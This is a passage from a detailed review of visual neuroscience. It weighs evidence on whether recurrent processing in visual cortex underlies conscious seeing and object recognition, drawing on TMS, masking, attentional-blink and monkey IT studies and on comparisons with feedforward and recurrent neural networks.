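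Tsuchiya and van Boxtel argued that recurrent processing is not sufficient for awareness, citing evidence that it occurs for objects made invisible by suppression. Lamme cannot easily reply that people saw the objects but were distracted or forgot them, because in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* he treats suppression, unlike inattention, as a true failure of vision. He does accept that some interactions between nearby features continue without awareness, so he can reply that the invisible objects evoked the wrong kind of recurrence. But that reply depends on a precise account of which kind produces awareness, and the theory still lacks one.

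### Magnetic stimulation of visual cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) briefly disrupts activity in part of the cortex with a magnetic pulse applied over the scalp. In 1989, Amassian and colleagues showed that a pulse over the back of the head can suppress visual perception (recounted in Kammer, 2007, *Masking visual stimuli by transcranial magnetic stimulation*). Experimenters can keep the display the same and vary only the timing of the pulse.

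In the studies that Lamme reviewed in 2006, a pulse over V1 and neighbouring early areas disrupted awareness when it came about 100 ms after the stimulus. Pulses over higher areas were effective earlier. This order suggests that V1 contributes again after the higher areas have responded, because V1 would be critical first if seeing only required signals to pass up through the visual areas. Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) concluded that fast projections from V5 back to V1 are necessary for visual awareness. People may still guess features of a stimulus correctly after a pulse over V1 has made it invisible, so the pulse does not always stop all processing of the stimulus.

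The order of the critical times is not conclusive. By the estimates given earlier, the first response in human V1 may not have peaked by 100 ms, so a pulse at that time could cut that response short as well as interfere with feedback. V5 also receives input that bypasses V1, since it still responds in monkeys with V1 damage. If some signals take this route, V5 could be critical early without sending feedback to V1.

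A TMS pulse that had an effect well after the first response would be easier to interpret. Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, combined TMS with EEG and identified two critical periods in people. *Integration* presents this work as a human parallel to the monkey recordings, in which V1 first signals a figure's edges and then its interior. Two separate periods are hard to explain by a single forward pass, and they support the claim that separating figure from background needs early visual cortex twice. This is evidence about awareness to the extent that people cannot see the figure without separating it from the background. Because TMS works by removing activity, it is poorly suited to showing that recurrent processing is sufficient for awareness.

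### Recurrent signals that people do not report

To argue that recurrent processing is sufficient for awareness, Lamme relies on experiments in which people attend to something else. Scholte and colleagues (2006) ran the experiment with letters and unnoticed squares described earlier. Lamme describes EEG, MEG and fMRI results from this experiment and a modified version of it. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields, and fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen. The recurrent signals stayed within visual areas when people did not report the squares, but were more widespread and possibly included frontal and parietal cortex when they did.

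To support his reply that people may have seen the squares and forgotten them, Lamme cites work on change blindness, the failure to notice a large change between two views of a scene. Landman and colleagues (2003) found that people briefly retain objects they are not attending to and can report them if asked in time, but lose them once a new scene appears or their eyes move. A question asked at the end of an experiment could easily come too late. But an unconscious representation might be just as short-lived, and attention at the time of the question might make it conscious. The finding therefore makes forgetting plausible but does not show that people saw the squares.

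In no-report experiments, researchers infer what someone sees from signs such as pupil size instead of asking them. Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating consciousness*, write that these experiments typically associate awareness with areas towards the back of the brain, whereas experiments with reports typically find frontal activity. This gives some support to theories that locate seeing in sensory areas. However, no-report experiments don't fully separate seeing from thinking, because people can think about a stimulus without reporting it, and that thinking may affect the recordings.

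### Masking compared with the attentional blink

The most informative human experiments compare the effects of masking and inattention on the same stimulus. In *Perceptual integration without conscious access*, Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) used Kanizsa figures, in which several discs, each with a wedge missing, create the illusion of a bright shape lying on top of them. Rotating the discs removes the illusion but keeps the physical input similar. They disrupted attention with the attentional blink, a period of about half a second after one target when people often miss the next.

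Eleven people watched a rapid stream of red shapes containing two black targets. At the end of each trial, they said whether each target had contained an illusory surface. This left them less time to forget than if they had been asked at the end of the experiment. The second target came either 300 ms after the first, during the attentional blink, or at least 600 ms after it. On half of the trials, a high-contrast mask made the second target hard to see.

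The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, to tell from the EEG whether an illusion was present. For the first target, it was most accurate at 264 ms and relied mainly on signals from the back of the head. Its accuracy for each figure also predicted how well people could tell that figure from its control, explaining 61% of the variation across 12 pairs. The signal therefore seems to be related to the illusion as people perceive it.

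Strong masks abolished this signal, but the classifier could still detect differences in contrast at 80–90 ms, so the early response had survived. The blink made people's answers less accurate but did not significantly reduce the signal at 264 ms. It did reduce a later signal, at 406 ms, which varied across conditions as people's answers did. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that the brain joins the discs into a figure before the person gains conscious access to it, and that the blink interferes only with access.

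This conclusion was stronger than the data allowed. A sample of 11 people can easily miss a moderate effect of attention. The masks also reduced performance to about chance, whereas the blink did not, so the masks might have reduced the signal more because they were the stronger manipulation. In a small control experiment with weaker masks, the signal fell along with performance, but some of it remained.

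In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems. They tested 30 people and adjusted the mask until people performed as well with it as they did during the attentional blink. The two conditions also matched in how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

| What the classifier detected | Time after the target | Effect of masking | Effect of the blink | Comparison at matched performance |
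|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 75–95 ms | Slight reduction | No significant effect | No significant difference |
| Illusory triangle, first peak | 200–250 ms | Reduction | Reduction | Weaker under masking |
| Illusory triangle, second peak | 375–475 ms | Reduction | Reduction | No significant difference |

People performed equally well under masking and inattention, so the difference between the two was real. But in this larger sample, the attentional blink also weakened the signal at 200–250 ms. Lamme can accept this because he allows that inattention can weaken visual responses, as long as the same visual functions still operate. However, this result counts against the earlier claim that the blink leaves integration unaffected.

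The masking results are evidence that seeing depends on feedback, but EEG does not record feedback directly. Noorman and colleagues infer local recurrent processing from the signal's timing, its location and earlier work on the illusion, and they call the signal a "putative" marker. Other studies of the same illusion have had mixed results. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, used two masking methods and found that people did not perceive the illusory contours when they were unaware of the shapes that produce them. Lamme reports in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* that, with suppression between the eyes, one study found that the illusion survived and another found that it did not. People with blindsight report the illusion when one of the shapes falls in their blind field, so part of the process may be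 unconscious.

The blink results bear on whether recurrent processing is enough for awareness, but they fit more than one theory. Lamme can say that people saw the triangle but could not access the experience, and Dehaene can say that the triangle was preconscious. People also performed well above chance during the blink, so they presumably saw some of the triangles, and those trials contributed to the average signal. The late signal is also an ambiguous marker of consciousness. It resembles the P300, a brain wave that often accompanies the detection of a target, but Murray and colleagues note that stimuli can evoke a P300 without awareness.

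### A feedforward account of seeing

These experiments generally assume that people do not see a stimulus they cannot detect. Linton (2021) argues in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* that this is a mistake. In his theory, visual experience reflects feedforward processing in layer 4 of V1, and feedback to other layers is used for judgements about what we see, such as how far away an object is. He regards the Kanizsa triangle as one of these judgements. If he is right, evidence that the illusion depends entirely on feedback would not show that seeing does.

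His argument about detection uses a display that fills a person's visual field and brightens in steps too small to notice. The person cannot tell any display from the one before it, but can easily tell the fourth from the first. At least some of the changes they could not detect must therefore have affected their experience.

This shows that an experience can change without the person noticing. The reason to think each small step had an effect is that the steps add up to a change the person can detect. The masking experiments provide no comparable evidence of a hidden experience of the masked square. There may have been one, but the argument gives no reason to believe it.

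Linton's charge of inconsistency is more serious. Lamme says that people who miss a sudden change between two scenes saw it but failed to access or remember it, yet he says that people do not see a stimulus hidden by a mask. Linton objects that this distinction rests only on people's behaviour, which Lamme distrusts as evidence elsewhere. If people also see masked stimuli but cannot report them, the masking experiments do not show that seeing requires recurrent processing.

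In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme answers that attention can reveal an unattended stimulus, but nothing the person does will reveal a well-masked one. This principled difference makes his treatment of the two cases less arbitrary than Linton suggests, but it is a difference in what people can access if they try. It supports a difference in experience only if we assume that people can access their experiences under the right conditions. Lamme could add that masking removes recurrent processing and inattention does not, but using this to defend the masking experiments would assume the theory they are meant to support.

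### Testing for experience without report

The same difficulty underlies the objection that experience without report cannot be tested. A prediction Lamme made in 2006 offers a partial way round it. Stimuli that evoke recurrent processing should affect learning according to how they look, such as their perceived colour, even if people cannot report what they have learned. Stimuli that evoke only a forward sweep should affect learning according to their physical properties, such as the wavelength of the light.

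*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* describes an experiment by Breitmeyer and colleagues that fits the second half of this prediction, although it measured response speed and not learning. Blue, green or white discs appeared briefly, followed by blue or green rings that masked them so well that people could not tell the discs apart. After a white disc, people named the colour of a green ring faster than that of a blue one, so the white disc had acted like a green disc. But when people had to name the disc's colour, they mistook white for blue more often than for green. The white light was physically closer to the green, so the unconscious effect matched the physical light and not the colour people tended to report.

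If Lamme is right, the same test on unattended discs should show effects that follow perceived colour. That result would support his view without relying on anyone reporting the disc. It would not be decisive, because the brain might work out how a colour looks before the person is conscious of it. Lamme cites conflicting experiments on whether colour constancy, which keeps a surface's apparent colour stable under different lighting, occurs without awareness.

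Adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories plan experiments together, have so far given only indirect evidence. The Cogitate collaboration, which published its results in 2025, tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system integrates information. Murray and colleagues report that it found evidence for and against each. Integrated information theory emphasises the back of the brain, as Lamme does, so its successes lend some support to sensory-area accounts in general, but they do not show that local recurrent processing produces experience. Another project, funded for 2020–2023, set out to compare higher-order theories with first-order theories, which include recurrent processing theory. Linton complains that such comparisons leave out a third option, that seeing requires neither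 frontal activity nor feedback to V1.

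## Recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex: feedforward networks fit the early response best

If feedforward networks resemble only the first wave of activity, which lasts roughly 100 ms, they should predict the early part of IT's response well and the later part badly. Experimenters can test this by fitting a network to IT's activity in 10 ms steps, but the studies that made these networks the leading models of IT did not divide the response this way.

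### The 2014 results

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT while monkeys looked at 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They ran thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that classified the objects better tended to predict IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those tuned for classification. The best network had four layers and predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as any earlier model they tested. Its second-highest layer predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4. A hypothetical model given only the correct category labels predicted IT less well than the network did, so category information cannot fully account for the network's fit.

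Cadieu and colleagues compared how well objects could be recognised from network features and from IT recordings. They took equal numbers of features and recording sites, added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings, and trained the same kind of classifier on both. One eight-layer network did as well as IT, while the older models performed much worse.

Both groups used the average over 70–170 ms described earlier. A score of 48.5% on such an average could come from a network that fits the whole period moderately well, or one that fits the first part very well and the rest badly. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream* that models with similar peak scores may carry out very different computations over time.

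### Images that AlexNet gets wrong

In their 2019 study, Kar and colleagues set out to refute the hypothesis that primates can recognise objects at a glance without recurrent processing. The hypothesis was reasonable because primates can identify an object within about 200 ms, which leaves little time for recurrent processing, and some researchers thought recurrent circuits worked more slowly and mattered mainly for learning.

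Earlier work had linked recurrence to particular kinds of image, such as those with partly hidden objects or crowded scenes. Kar and colleagues looked for images that monkeys and people recognise easily and AlexNet does not, so that they would not have to guess which kinds mattered. They assumed these images would be the most likely to need recurrence.

Kar and colleagues used 1,320 images, 132 for each of ten objects, including a bear, a chair and a face. Most showed computer-generated objects in varied positions on unrelated backgrounds, and 200 were ordinary photographs. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each image for 100 ms, followed by a blank screen for 100 ms. They then chose between the object in the image and one of the other nine. To have AlexNet do the same task, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each object on the features in the network's second-to-last layer and tested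 the classifiers on new images.

They scored performance on each image as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correct choices for that image, averaged over the nine alternatives. The false-alarm rate reflects errors on images of the other objects. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56.

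An image counted as a challenge image if the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. For example, if both had a false alarm rate of 10% and the monkeys had a hit rate of 90%, AlexNet's hit rate would be about 41%. An image counted as a control image if the two d′ scores differed by no more than 0.4. There were 266 challenge images and 149 control images. The other 905 were in neither group.

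Kar and colleagues could not see any property that distinguished the two groups of images. Monkeys took about 12 ms longer to respond to the challenge images, and people took 25 ms longer. Those delays suggest extra processing, but they could arise anywhere between the eye and the movement that reports the choice.

### Object solution time

To find out whether the delay was already present in IT, Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites there while the two monkeys did the task. For each image they calculated an object solution time, in four steps:

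1. Count the spikes at every site in each 10 ms period after the image appears, which gives a list of 424 numbers per period.
2. For each period separately, train ten linear classifiers, one per object, on some of the images and apply them to the rest.
3. Convert the classifiers' output for each image into a d′, in the same way as for the monkeys' choices.
4. Find the time at which this d′ comes within the margin of error of the monkeys' d′ for the same image.

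The object solution time is the moment when a weighted sum of IT activity identifies the object as reliably as the animal does. The classifiers reached the monkeys' accuracy on about 91% of the challenge images and 97% of the control images. The median solution time was 145 ms for challenge images and 115 ms for controls.

The measure needs separate classifiers for each period because the pattern of activity that identifies an object changes over time. Classifiers trained on activity at 110–120 ms lost more than half their accuracy when Kar and colleagues applied them to activity after 140 ms. So the later solutions do not come from a stable pattern gradually becoming clearer.

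A delay of 30 ms could have causes that have nothing to do with recurrence. Kar and colleagues tested several of them.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signals about challenge images reach IT later | Compare when neurons start to respond | A difference of 0.17 ms in IT and no significant difference in V4 |
| Slow neurons carry the solutions to challenge images | Analyse the fastest and slowest quarters of IT sites separately | Delay of about 22 ms in the fastest and 18 ms in the slowest |
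| Challenge images have less contrast | Correlate contrast with solution time | No significant correlation (−0.04) |
| The images differ in other simple properties | Equalise brightness, contrast and spatial frequencies, then record again | Delay of about 24 ms |
| The delay depends on doing the task | Record while monkeys only look at the images | Delay of about 28 ms |
| The delay results from training | Analyse earlier recordings from two untrained monkeys | Delay of about 34 ms, compared with 30 ms in matched data from trained monkeys |

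The tests on contrast and other simple properties make it unlikely that the challenge images were just harder to see. Around 150 ms after onset, these images also evoked about 17% more firing in IT than the control images did. Kar and colleagues suggest that recurrent circuits may supply the additional input.

Recurrent processing theory holds that recurrence among visual areas requires neither a task nor a report. The late solutions appeared during passive viewing and in untrained monkeys, so whatever produces them seems to run automatically. This doesn't show that it runs without attention, because the pictures appeared at the centre of the monkey's gaze with nothing else to look at. The squares that people failed to notice, by contrast, appeared while they were watching a stream of letters.

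### The fit to AlexNet falls over time

At 90–110 ms, AlexNet's features predicted 44.3% of the explainable variance in IT. At later times, when IT had solved many of the challenge images, they predicted less than 20%. Noisier late responses cannot explain the drop, because the score corrects for noise and the responses remained fairly reliable.

A change in the neurons' preferences also can't explain the low late score without a further assumption. Kar and colleagues refitted the regression for each 10 ms period, so the weights on AlexNet's fixed features could change over time. A neuron could respond to quite different things at 100 ms and at 180 ms, and AlexNet would still predict both responses well if each were a weighted sum of its features. A low score late in the response means that the neurons have come to depend on something about the image that a weighted sum of these features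 doesn't capture.

The drop from 44.3% to under 20% overstates the change in the neurons, though, because the two figures come from different sets of images. At each time point, Kar and colleagues included only images whose solution time was at that point or later, so the early score covers almost all the images, while the late scores cover only those with late solution times, many of them challenge images. If AlexNet predicted responses to easy images well and to hard ones badly at every time point, its score would fall even if the neurons' responses never changed.

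In a supplementary analysis, Kar and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the control and challenge images separately and keeping the same images in each group from 90 to 190 ms. AlexNet's score fell for both groups but fell further for the challenge images, and the difference between the groups was significant after 130 ms. The decline is therefore real, but the change of images may explain part of the difference between the two headline figures.

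Some of the poor fit on challenge images also follows from how Kar and colleagues chose them. A linear classifier fails on these images when it uses AlexNet's features and succeeds when it uses IT's late activity. If a weighted sum of the features could reproduce that activity exactly, a classifier using the features could succeed too. AlexNet's features therefore could not have predicted IT's late response to these images perfectly. The smaller decline for control images is better evidence of a general change, because AlexNet identifies those objects about as well as the monkeys do.

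### Deeper networks and CORnet

Some feedforward networks do better than AlexNet. Kar and colleagues compared three eight-layer networks, including AlexNet, with four that had more than 20 layers. The deeper networks predicted 5.8 percentage points more of the variance in activity at 150–250 ms and recognised more of the challenge images. The images they still got wrong had even longer solution times in IT than the original challenge images.

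Kar and colleagues also tested CORnet, a network with four stages that correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. CORnet is recurrent because its IT stage repeatedly processes its own earlier output, over five passes. It predicted late responses better than the eight-layer networks did. The first two passes better predicted IT's activity at 70–100 ms, and later passes, especially the fourth, better predicted its activity at 170–200 ms.

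CORnet's match in time is more informative than its overall score, since a feedforward network has no sequence of states to compare with the neurons' activity over time. But each pass also adds a nonlinear step, as another layer would, so the late activity might need more processing steps without needing a loop. Kar and colleagues suggest that very deep networks use their extra layers to partly approximate what the brain does with recurrent circuits. On their evidence, AlexNet's poor fit late in the response is a sign that IT has done more processing than AlexNet, and the brain's anatomy makes recurrence a plausible way for it to do this.

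### Masking the images

If the monkeys need IT's late activity to recognise the challenge images, interrupting processing early should reduce their accuracy more on those images than on the control images. Kar and colleagues repeated the task with a mask, a scrambled pattern that appeared immediately after the image and stayed for 500 ms. They varied how long the image was visible before the mask appeared.

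| Image duration | Advantage of control over challenge images (median difference in d′) |
|---|---|
| 34 ms | 0.50 |
| 67 ms | 0.81 |
| 100 ms | 0.33 |
| 134 ms | 0.40 |
| 267 ms | −0.02 |

(Kar and colleagues give the fourth duration as 134 ms in some places and 167 ms in others.) The monkeys did significantly worse on the challenge images than on the control images at every duration except 267 ms, at which they did equally well on both. This fits the idea that challenge images take longer to process. The gap was smaller at 34 ms than at 67 ms, perhaps because such a short exposure made many of the control images hard too.

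As in the masking experiments on awareness, the mask may have weakened or shortened the whole response. This experiment measured only the monkeys' choices, not the mask's effect on IT. A longer exposure also gives the visual system more input, which could help most with difficult images even in a system without loops. The task tests only whether the monkey can identify the object, so a monkey that chose wrongly may still have seen something.

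### From "late" to "recurrent"

Kar and colleagues conclude that recurrent circuits are critical for recognising the challenge images. They call this the most parsimonious interpretation of their results. It may well be right, but they inferred the recurrence from a delay rather than observing it.

A 30 ms delay is long enough for at least two additional processing stages, if each takes 10 to 15 ms. Those stages could involve a loop between IT and earlier visual areas, signals from prefrontal or perirhinal cortex, connections within IT, or loops through structures beneath the cortex. Kar and colleagues cannot rule out any of these. Dunnhofer and colleagues list the hippocampus, the amygdala and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, as other areas that can influence IT.

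If the late solutions in IT depended on signals from prefrontal cortex, they would involve recurrence in the broad sense, but not the local recurrence that Lamme considers sufficient for consciousness.

A delay might also arise without any loop, because some signals could reach IT later through slower forward routes. IT neurons begin to respond to both groups of images at the same time, but this shows only when the first signals arrive. The analysis of fast and slow IT sites counts against the idea that late solutions are confined to neurons that start late, but a neuron that starts early can still receive some of its input late. Lamme accepts a similar possibility for the late responses of face neurons. To separate these explanations, experimenters need to suppress one circuit at a time and test whether the late solutions disappear, as Kar and colleagues recommend. The solution times from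 Kar and colleagues would help, because they identify the images that the suppression should affect most.

### Late activity as an error signal

Work by Kar and colleagues suggests that late activity in IT helps identify objects. Issa and colleagues propose that some of this activity has a different function. In their experiment, described earlier, neurons in posterior IT at first responded more strongly to arrangements of parts that matched a real face, but by 100 ms this preference had reversed.

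The reversal occurred because firing to realistic arrangements dropped by 18% between the early and late periods, while firing to unrealistic arrangements hardly changed. By contrast, 78% of sites in anterior IT, the highest stage, responded more strongly to the realistic arrangements in both periods.

Issa and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which higher stages predict the activity of lower ones, and some neurons in the lower stage signal the error:

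error = features present − features predicted

Suppose anterior IT has registered a face and predicts an eye towards one side of the outline. If the eye is there, the error is small and the neurons that signal it fire less, but if the face has a single eye in the middle, the prediction is wrong and they keep firing. In simulations, a model of this kind reproduced the pattern across the three stages of IT. The circuits without feedback failed to do so, as did one whose feedback strengthened whatever interpretation the higher stage had reached. The result therefore depended on what the feedback computed, not just on whether feedback was present.

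The recordings give some support for a signal from higher stages. Across 20 images, those that evoked strong early responses in anterior IT tended to evoke weak late responses in posterior IT, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was −0.52 for early responses in central IT, which lies between the two. Posterior IT's own early response hardly predicted its late response (0.07).

These correlations do not prove that the predictions travel backwards from anterior IT, because a circuit inside posterior IT could compute them. Issa and colleagues propose silencing the higher stages to test this. They also acknowledge that their data do not constrain the model enough. Of 115 sites in posterior IT, 43 showed a significant shift away from realistic faces, and all the images were variations on a single monkey's face.

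If the error account is right, some of the late activity in IT may guide learning by indicating where the brain's expectations were wrong. This makes it harder to treat late activity as a sign of conscious seeing. Lamme links seeing to the recurrence that organises features into objects. An error signal is also recurrent, but it is weakest when the parts form a normal face, which is presumably when the brain has succeeded in organising them. A late response in IT might therefore reflect either process, and researchers cannot tell which from its timing.

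### IT's code changes during the response

Other recordings confirm that what IT neurons represent changes during their response. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* reports that the images that drive IT neurons best at first are simpler, or have fewer parts, than those that drive them best later. The neurons' preferences also correlated with the early layers of a deep network sooner and more briefly than with the deeper layers. Over the course of a response, IT seems to go through something like the progression from simple to complex found across the visual areas before it.

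Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that neurons that respond selectively to faces first used a general code that served to detect a face. Then, in less than 20 ms, the population switched to a code suited to telling faces apart. The neurons began to respond to finer differences between faces, and some of their original preferences reversed. The switch did not occur for other objects.

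The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) concludes that artificial networks may not fully model primate vision, because their units have stable preferences. This is true of a feedforward network as a model of the neurons' behaviour over time, since it gives only one response to a picture. But the network may still contain the information in the later code. The regression used by Kar and colleagues illustrates that one fixed set of features can predict two different codes if the weights are free to change. Whether a particular network can predict the code after the switch depends on its features.

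### Two transfers from V4 to IT

The studies so far compare an early response, presumed to be mostly feedforward, with a later one. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) examined the early response itself in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*. They recorded simultaneously from V1, V4 and IT in two monkeys that viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories without doing a task. Their main analyses used local field potentials, which are voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells around an electrode.

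Anthes and colleagues wanted to know when V4 contains information that is about to appear in IT. For each time t and delay d, they fitted two linear models:

- Model 1 predicts IT at time t from IT at time t − d.
- Model 2 predicts IT at time t from both IT and V4 at time t − d.

If Model 2 predicts better, V4 activity contained information about IT's next state that IT's own earlier activity did not provide. The comparison covered 6,040 combinations of time and delay. A single wave passing from V4 to IT should produce one period in which V4 improves the prediction, but there were two. V4 activity at 46 ms predicted IT activity at 74 ms, and V4 activity around 80 ms predicted IT activity at about 120 ms.

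These times are earlier than the 86 ms average for V4 in the table near the start. An average doesn't show how early the fastest neurons respond, and field potentials partly reflect the input that cells receive before they fire. Anthes and colleagues report the two periods only for field potentials, so it remains to be shown that spikes have the same timing.

The two transfers carried different information. The weights that best predicted IT from V4 were similar within each period but differed between them. Anthes and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the predicted IT activity with the layers of ResNet18, an 18-layer feedforward network trained to classify photographs. Activity predicted by the first transfer resembled the network's early layers, which represent simple features, while activity predicted by the second resembled its late layers, which are closer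 to categories. Each transfer also explained part of the recorded IT activity that the other did not, the first at 56–96 ms and the second at 106–152 ms.

Anthes and colleagues also tested how much of the information about category is available in IT at a single moment. They trained classifiers to pick the category from 100 possibilities, where guessing would be right 1% of the time, and tested them on photographs not used in training. The table gives the results for one monkey.

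| Classifier | IT activity it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Best single 10 ms period | 23.5% |
| Linear | Average over 70–170 ms | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network | The same average, repeated at every step | 25.4% |
| Recurrent network | 20 periods from 50 to 240 ms, in scrambled order during training | 30% |
| Recurrent network | The same 20 periods in their true order | 42.5% |

The recurrent classifier gained almost nothing when it received only the average (third row), so its greater power alone does not explain its better results. The difference between the last two rows shows that the order of the activity matters. The time course also gave better results than the average in the second monkey and when Anthes and colleagues used spiking activity from many neurons instead of field potentials.

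Two features of the comparison make the gain harder to interpret. The recurrent classifier received activity up to 240 ms, while the average stopped at 170 ms, so some of the improvement may come from information that arrived after any first wave. Anthes and colleagues also did not report results for a linear classifier with separate weights for each of the 20 periods, which might recover much of the same information without recurrent processing. The result does show that averaging over the usual period discards a great deal of information about category, but the rest of the brain may not use it.

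### Where the sweep ends

The second transfer from V4 might occur because information travels to IT along forward routes of different speeds, with the more complex features taking longer. It might also occur because feedback or connections within V4 changed its activity before it sent the second set of signals. The two V4 times are 34 ms apart, which is long enough for a signal to reach IT and return at about 10 ms per stage. The linear models cannot distinguish between these possibilities or rule out a third area that drives both V4 and IT. Anthes and colleagues describe their models as correlational and call for experiments that intervene in the exchange.

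In the second case, the signals would pass from V4 to IT through feedforward connections but would carry the results of recurrent processing. A signal's direction would then no longer show whether the processing behind it was purely feedforward. Its timing would not show this either, because both transfers fall largely within the 100 ms over which Yamins and colleagues and Cadieu and colleagues averaged the responses.

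AlexNet predicted IT best at 90–110 ms, around the changeover between the two transfers. The comparison is loose because the studies used different animals and different signals, but it suggests that the part of the response that feedforward networks predict well is not simply the first information to arrive. The second transfer resembled the late layers of ResNet18, so a feedforward network can compute that kind of content, even if the brain uses recurrent processing to produce it.

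Recurrent processing theory could still be true without a sharp boundary at 100 ms, because Lamme's distinction concerns whether areas exchange signals, and his evidence comes from lesions as well as timing. But its proponents could not treat all activity in the first 100 ms as the unconscious sweep, because some of it may already depend on recurrence. They would also have to explain why such early recurrence, if it exists, is not yet enough for seeing, or accept that seeing may begin sooner than Lamme has proposed.

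## Recurrent networks tested against brain responses over time

A recurrent network's response to a still picture changes from one time step to the next, so researchers can compare it with brain activity moment by moment. Several groups have found that recurrent networks match the later part of the brain's response better than feedforward networks do. But recurrent connections also give a network more parameters, more processing steps and a longer response, and any of these might improve the match.

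### How a recurrent layer works

Besides the output of the layer below, a recurrent layer receives its own earlier output and, in some designs, the earlier output of the layer above. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, used this rule:

hₙ(t) = [Bₙ ∗ hₙ₋₁(t − 1) + Lₙ ∗ hₙ(t − 1) + Tₙ ∗ hₙ₊₁(t − 1) + bₙ]₊

Here hₙ(t) is the grid of numbers that layer n produces at time step t. Bₙ, Lₙ and Tₙ are the filters for bottom-up, lateral and top-down input. The symbol ∗ means sliding a filter over a grid, and bₙ is a constant for each feature. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative results into zeros. If every weight in Lₙ and Tₙ is zero, the rule describes an ordinary feedforward layer.

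The lateral term makes a unit's response depend on its neighbours' responses one step earlier. For example, a unit that responds to part of an edge could respond more strongly if the units beside it have detected the rest of the edge. With small filters, this influence spreads only a short distance per step. Feedback carries information across the picture faster, because a unit in a higher layer combines information from a large part of it. Pooling makes the higher layer's grid smaller, so the network has to resize the feedback before adding it to the other inputs.

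The timing of the steps also matters. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018) let each layer take one time step, which they equated with 10 ms. Signals from a picture then move up the network one layer at a time, and feedback can reach a lower layer before the first signals reach the top. Recurrent networks more often treat a whole pass from input to output as a single step.

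The usual training method for recurrent networks, according to van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, is backpropagation through time. The algorithm treats the time steps as a chain of layers, measures the error in the output, and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed. Because the same filter acts at every step, the algorithm adds up the filter's contributions across steps and makes a single change to it.

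A recurrent network can be trained to reduce either errors in labelling objects or mismatches with brain recordings. Training on labels tests whether learning to recognise objects is enough to produce a brain-like time course, while training on recordings tests only whether a given design can produce one. In *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) fitted a network's recurrent weights to the firing of monkey neurons. The network predicted responses to new images and in neurons it had not been fitted to, but it no longer performed well at recognising objects.

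### Loops as a substitute for size

Nayebi and colleagues (2018) asked whether loops could make a small network as accurate as a larger one. They added loops to a six-layer network similar to AlexNet and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of extra parameters, they also trained copies of each recurrent network that ran for just enough steps to use every connection once. Standard recurrent circuits from other areas of machine learning improved accuracy slightly, but hardly more than these copies did. Adding layers or filters improved accuracy more, with fewer parameters.

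A new circuit worked better. It used the layer's current state to control how much new input to let in, and it passed the first input to the next layer unchanged. Nayebi and colleagues then automatically searched thousands of designs. More than 80% of those in the initial random phase failed. Most long-range feedback connections made recognition worse, though a few improved it. A network from this search came close to the accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer feedforward network, with about 75% of its parameters and little more than half as many layers.

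In the 2021 study, the networks' accuracy was more closely related to their number of units, which correspond roughly to neurons, than to their number of parameters, which correspond roughly to synapses. Nayebi and colleagues proposed that loops allow the ventral stream to recognise objects well with fewer neurons. Their networks show that loops can compensate for having fewer units, but they don't establish whether the brain evolved loops for this reason. The recurrent networks that combined high accuracy with few units were also among those that best matched the timing of responses in IT.

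Kubilius and colleagues aimed for a similarly compact design with CORnet-S, which has the same four stages as the CORnet that Kar and colleagues tested. The last three stages, V2, V4 and IT, have loops. V2 and IT each run twice per picture and V4 runs four times, and each pass after the first takes the previous pass's output as its input. Each of these areas uses its original input only in the first pass, so CORnet-S does not combine new input with an earlier state as the rule above does. It also has no feedback between areas. In effect, it is close to a deeper feedforward network in which some neighbouring layers share their filters.

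CORnet-S classified 73.1% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 57.7% for AlexNet. When Kubilius and colleagues varied the design, having at least a few repetitions mattered most for matching average responses in V4 and IT and for matching human choices. More repetitions brought no further gain. They trained all the variants with the same settings and acknowledge that tailoring the settings to each one might have narrowed the differences.

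### Predicting time courses in V4 and IT

In their main test in 2021, Nayebi and colleagues measured how well networks trained only with object labels predicted monkeys' responses in V4 and IT to pictures shown for 100 ms. As in earlier studies, they predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of network features, but they kept the weights the same for the whole 260 ms, whereas Kar and colleagues had refitted them every 10 ms. Nayebi and colleagues reasoned that refitting breaks the link between model units and neurons, because a neuron keeps its identity throughout a response.

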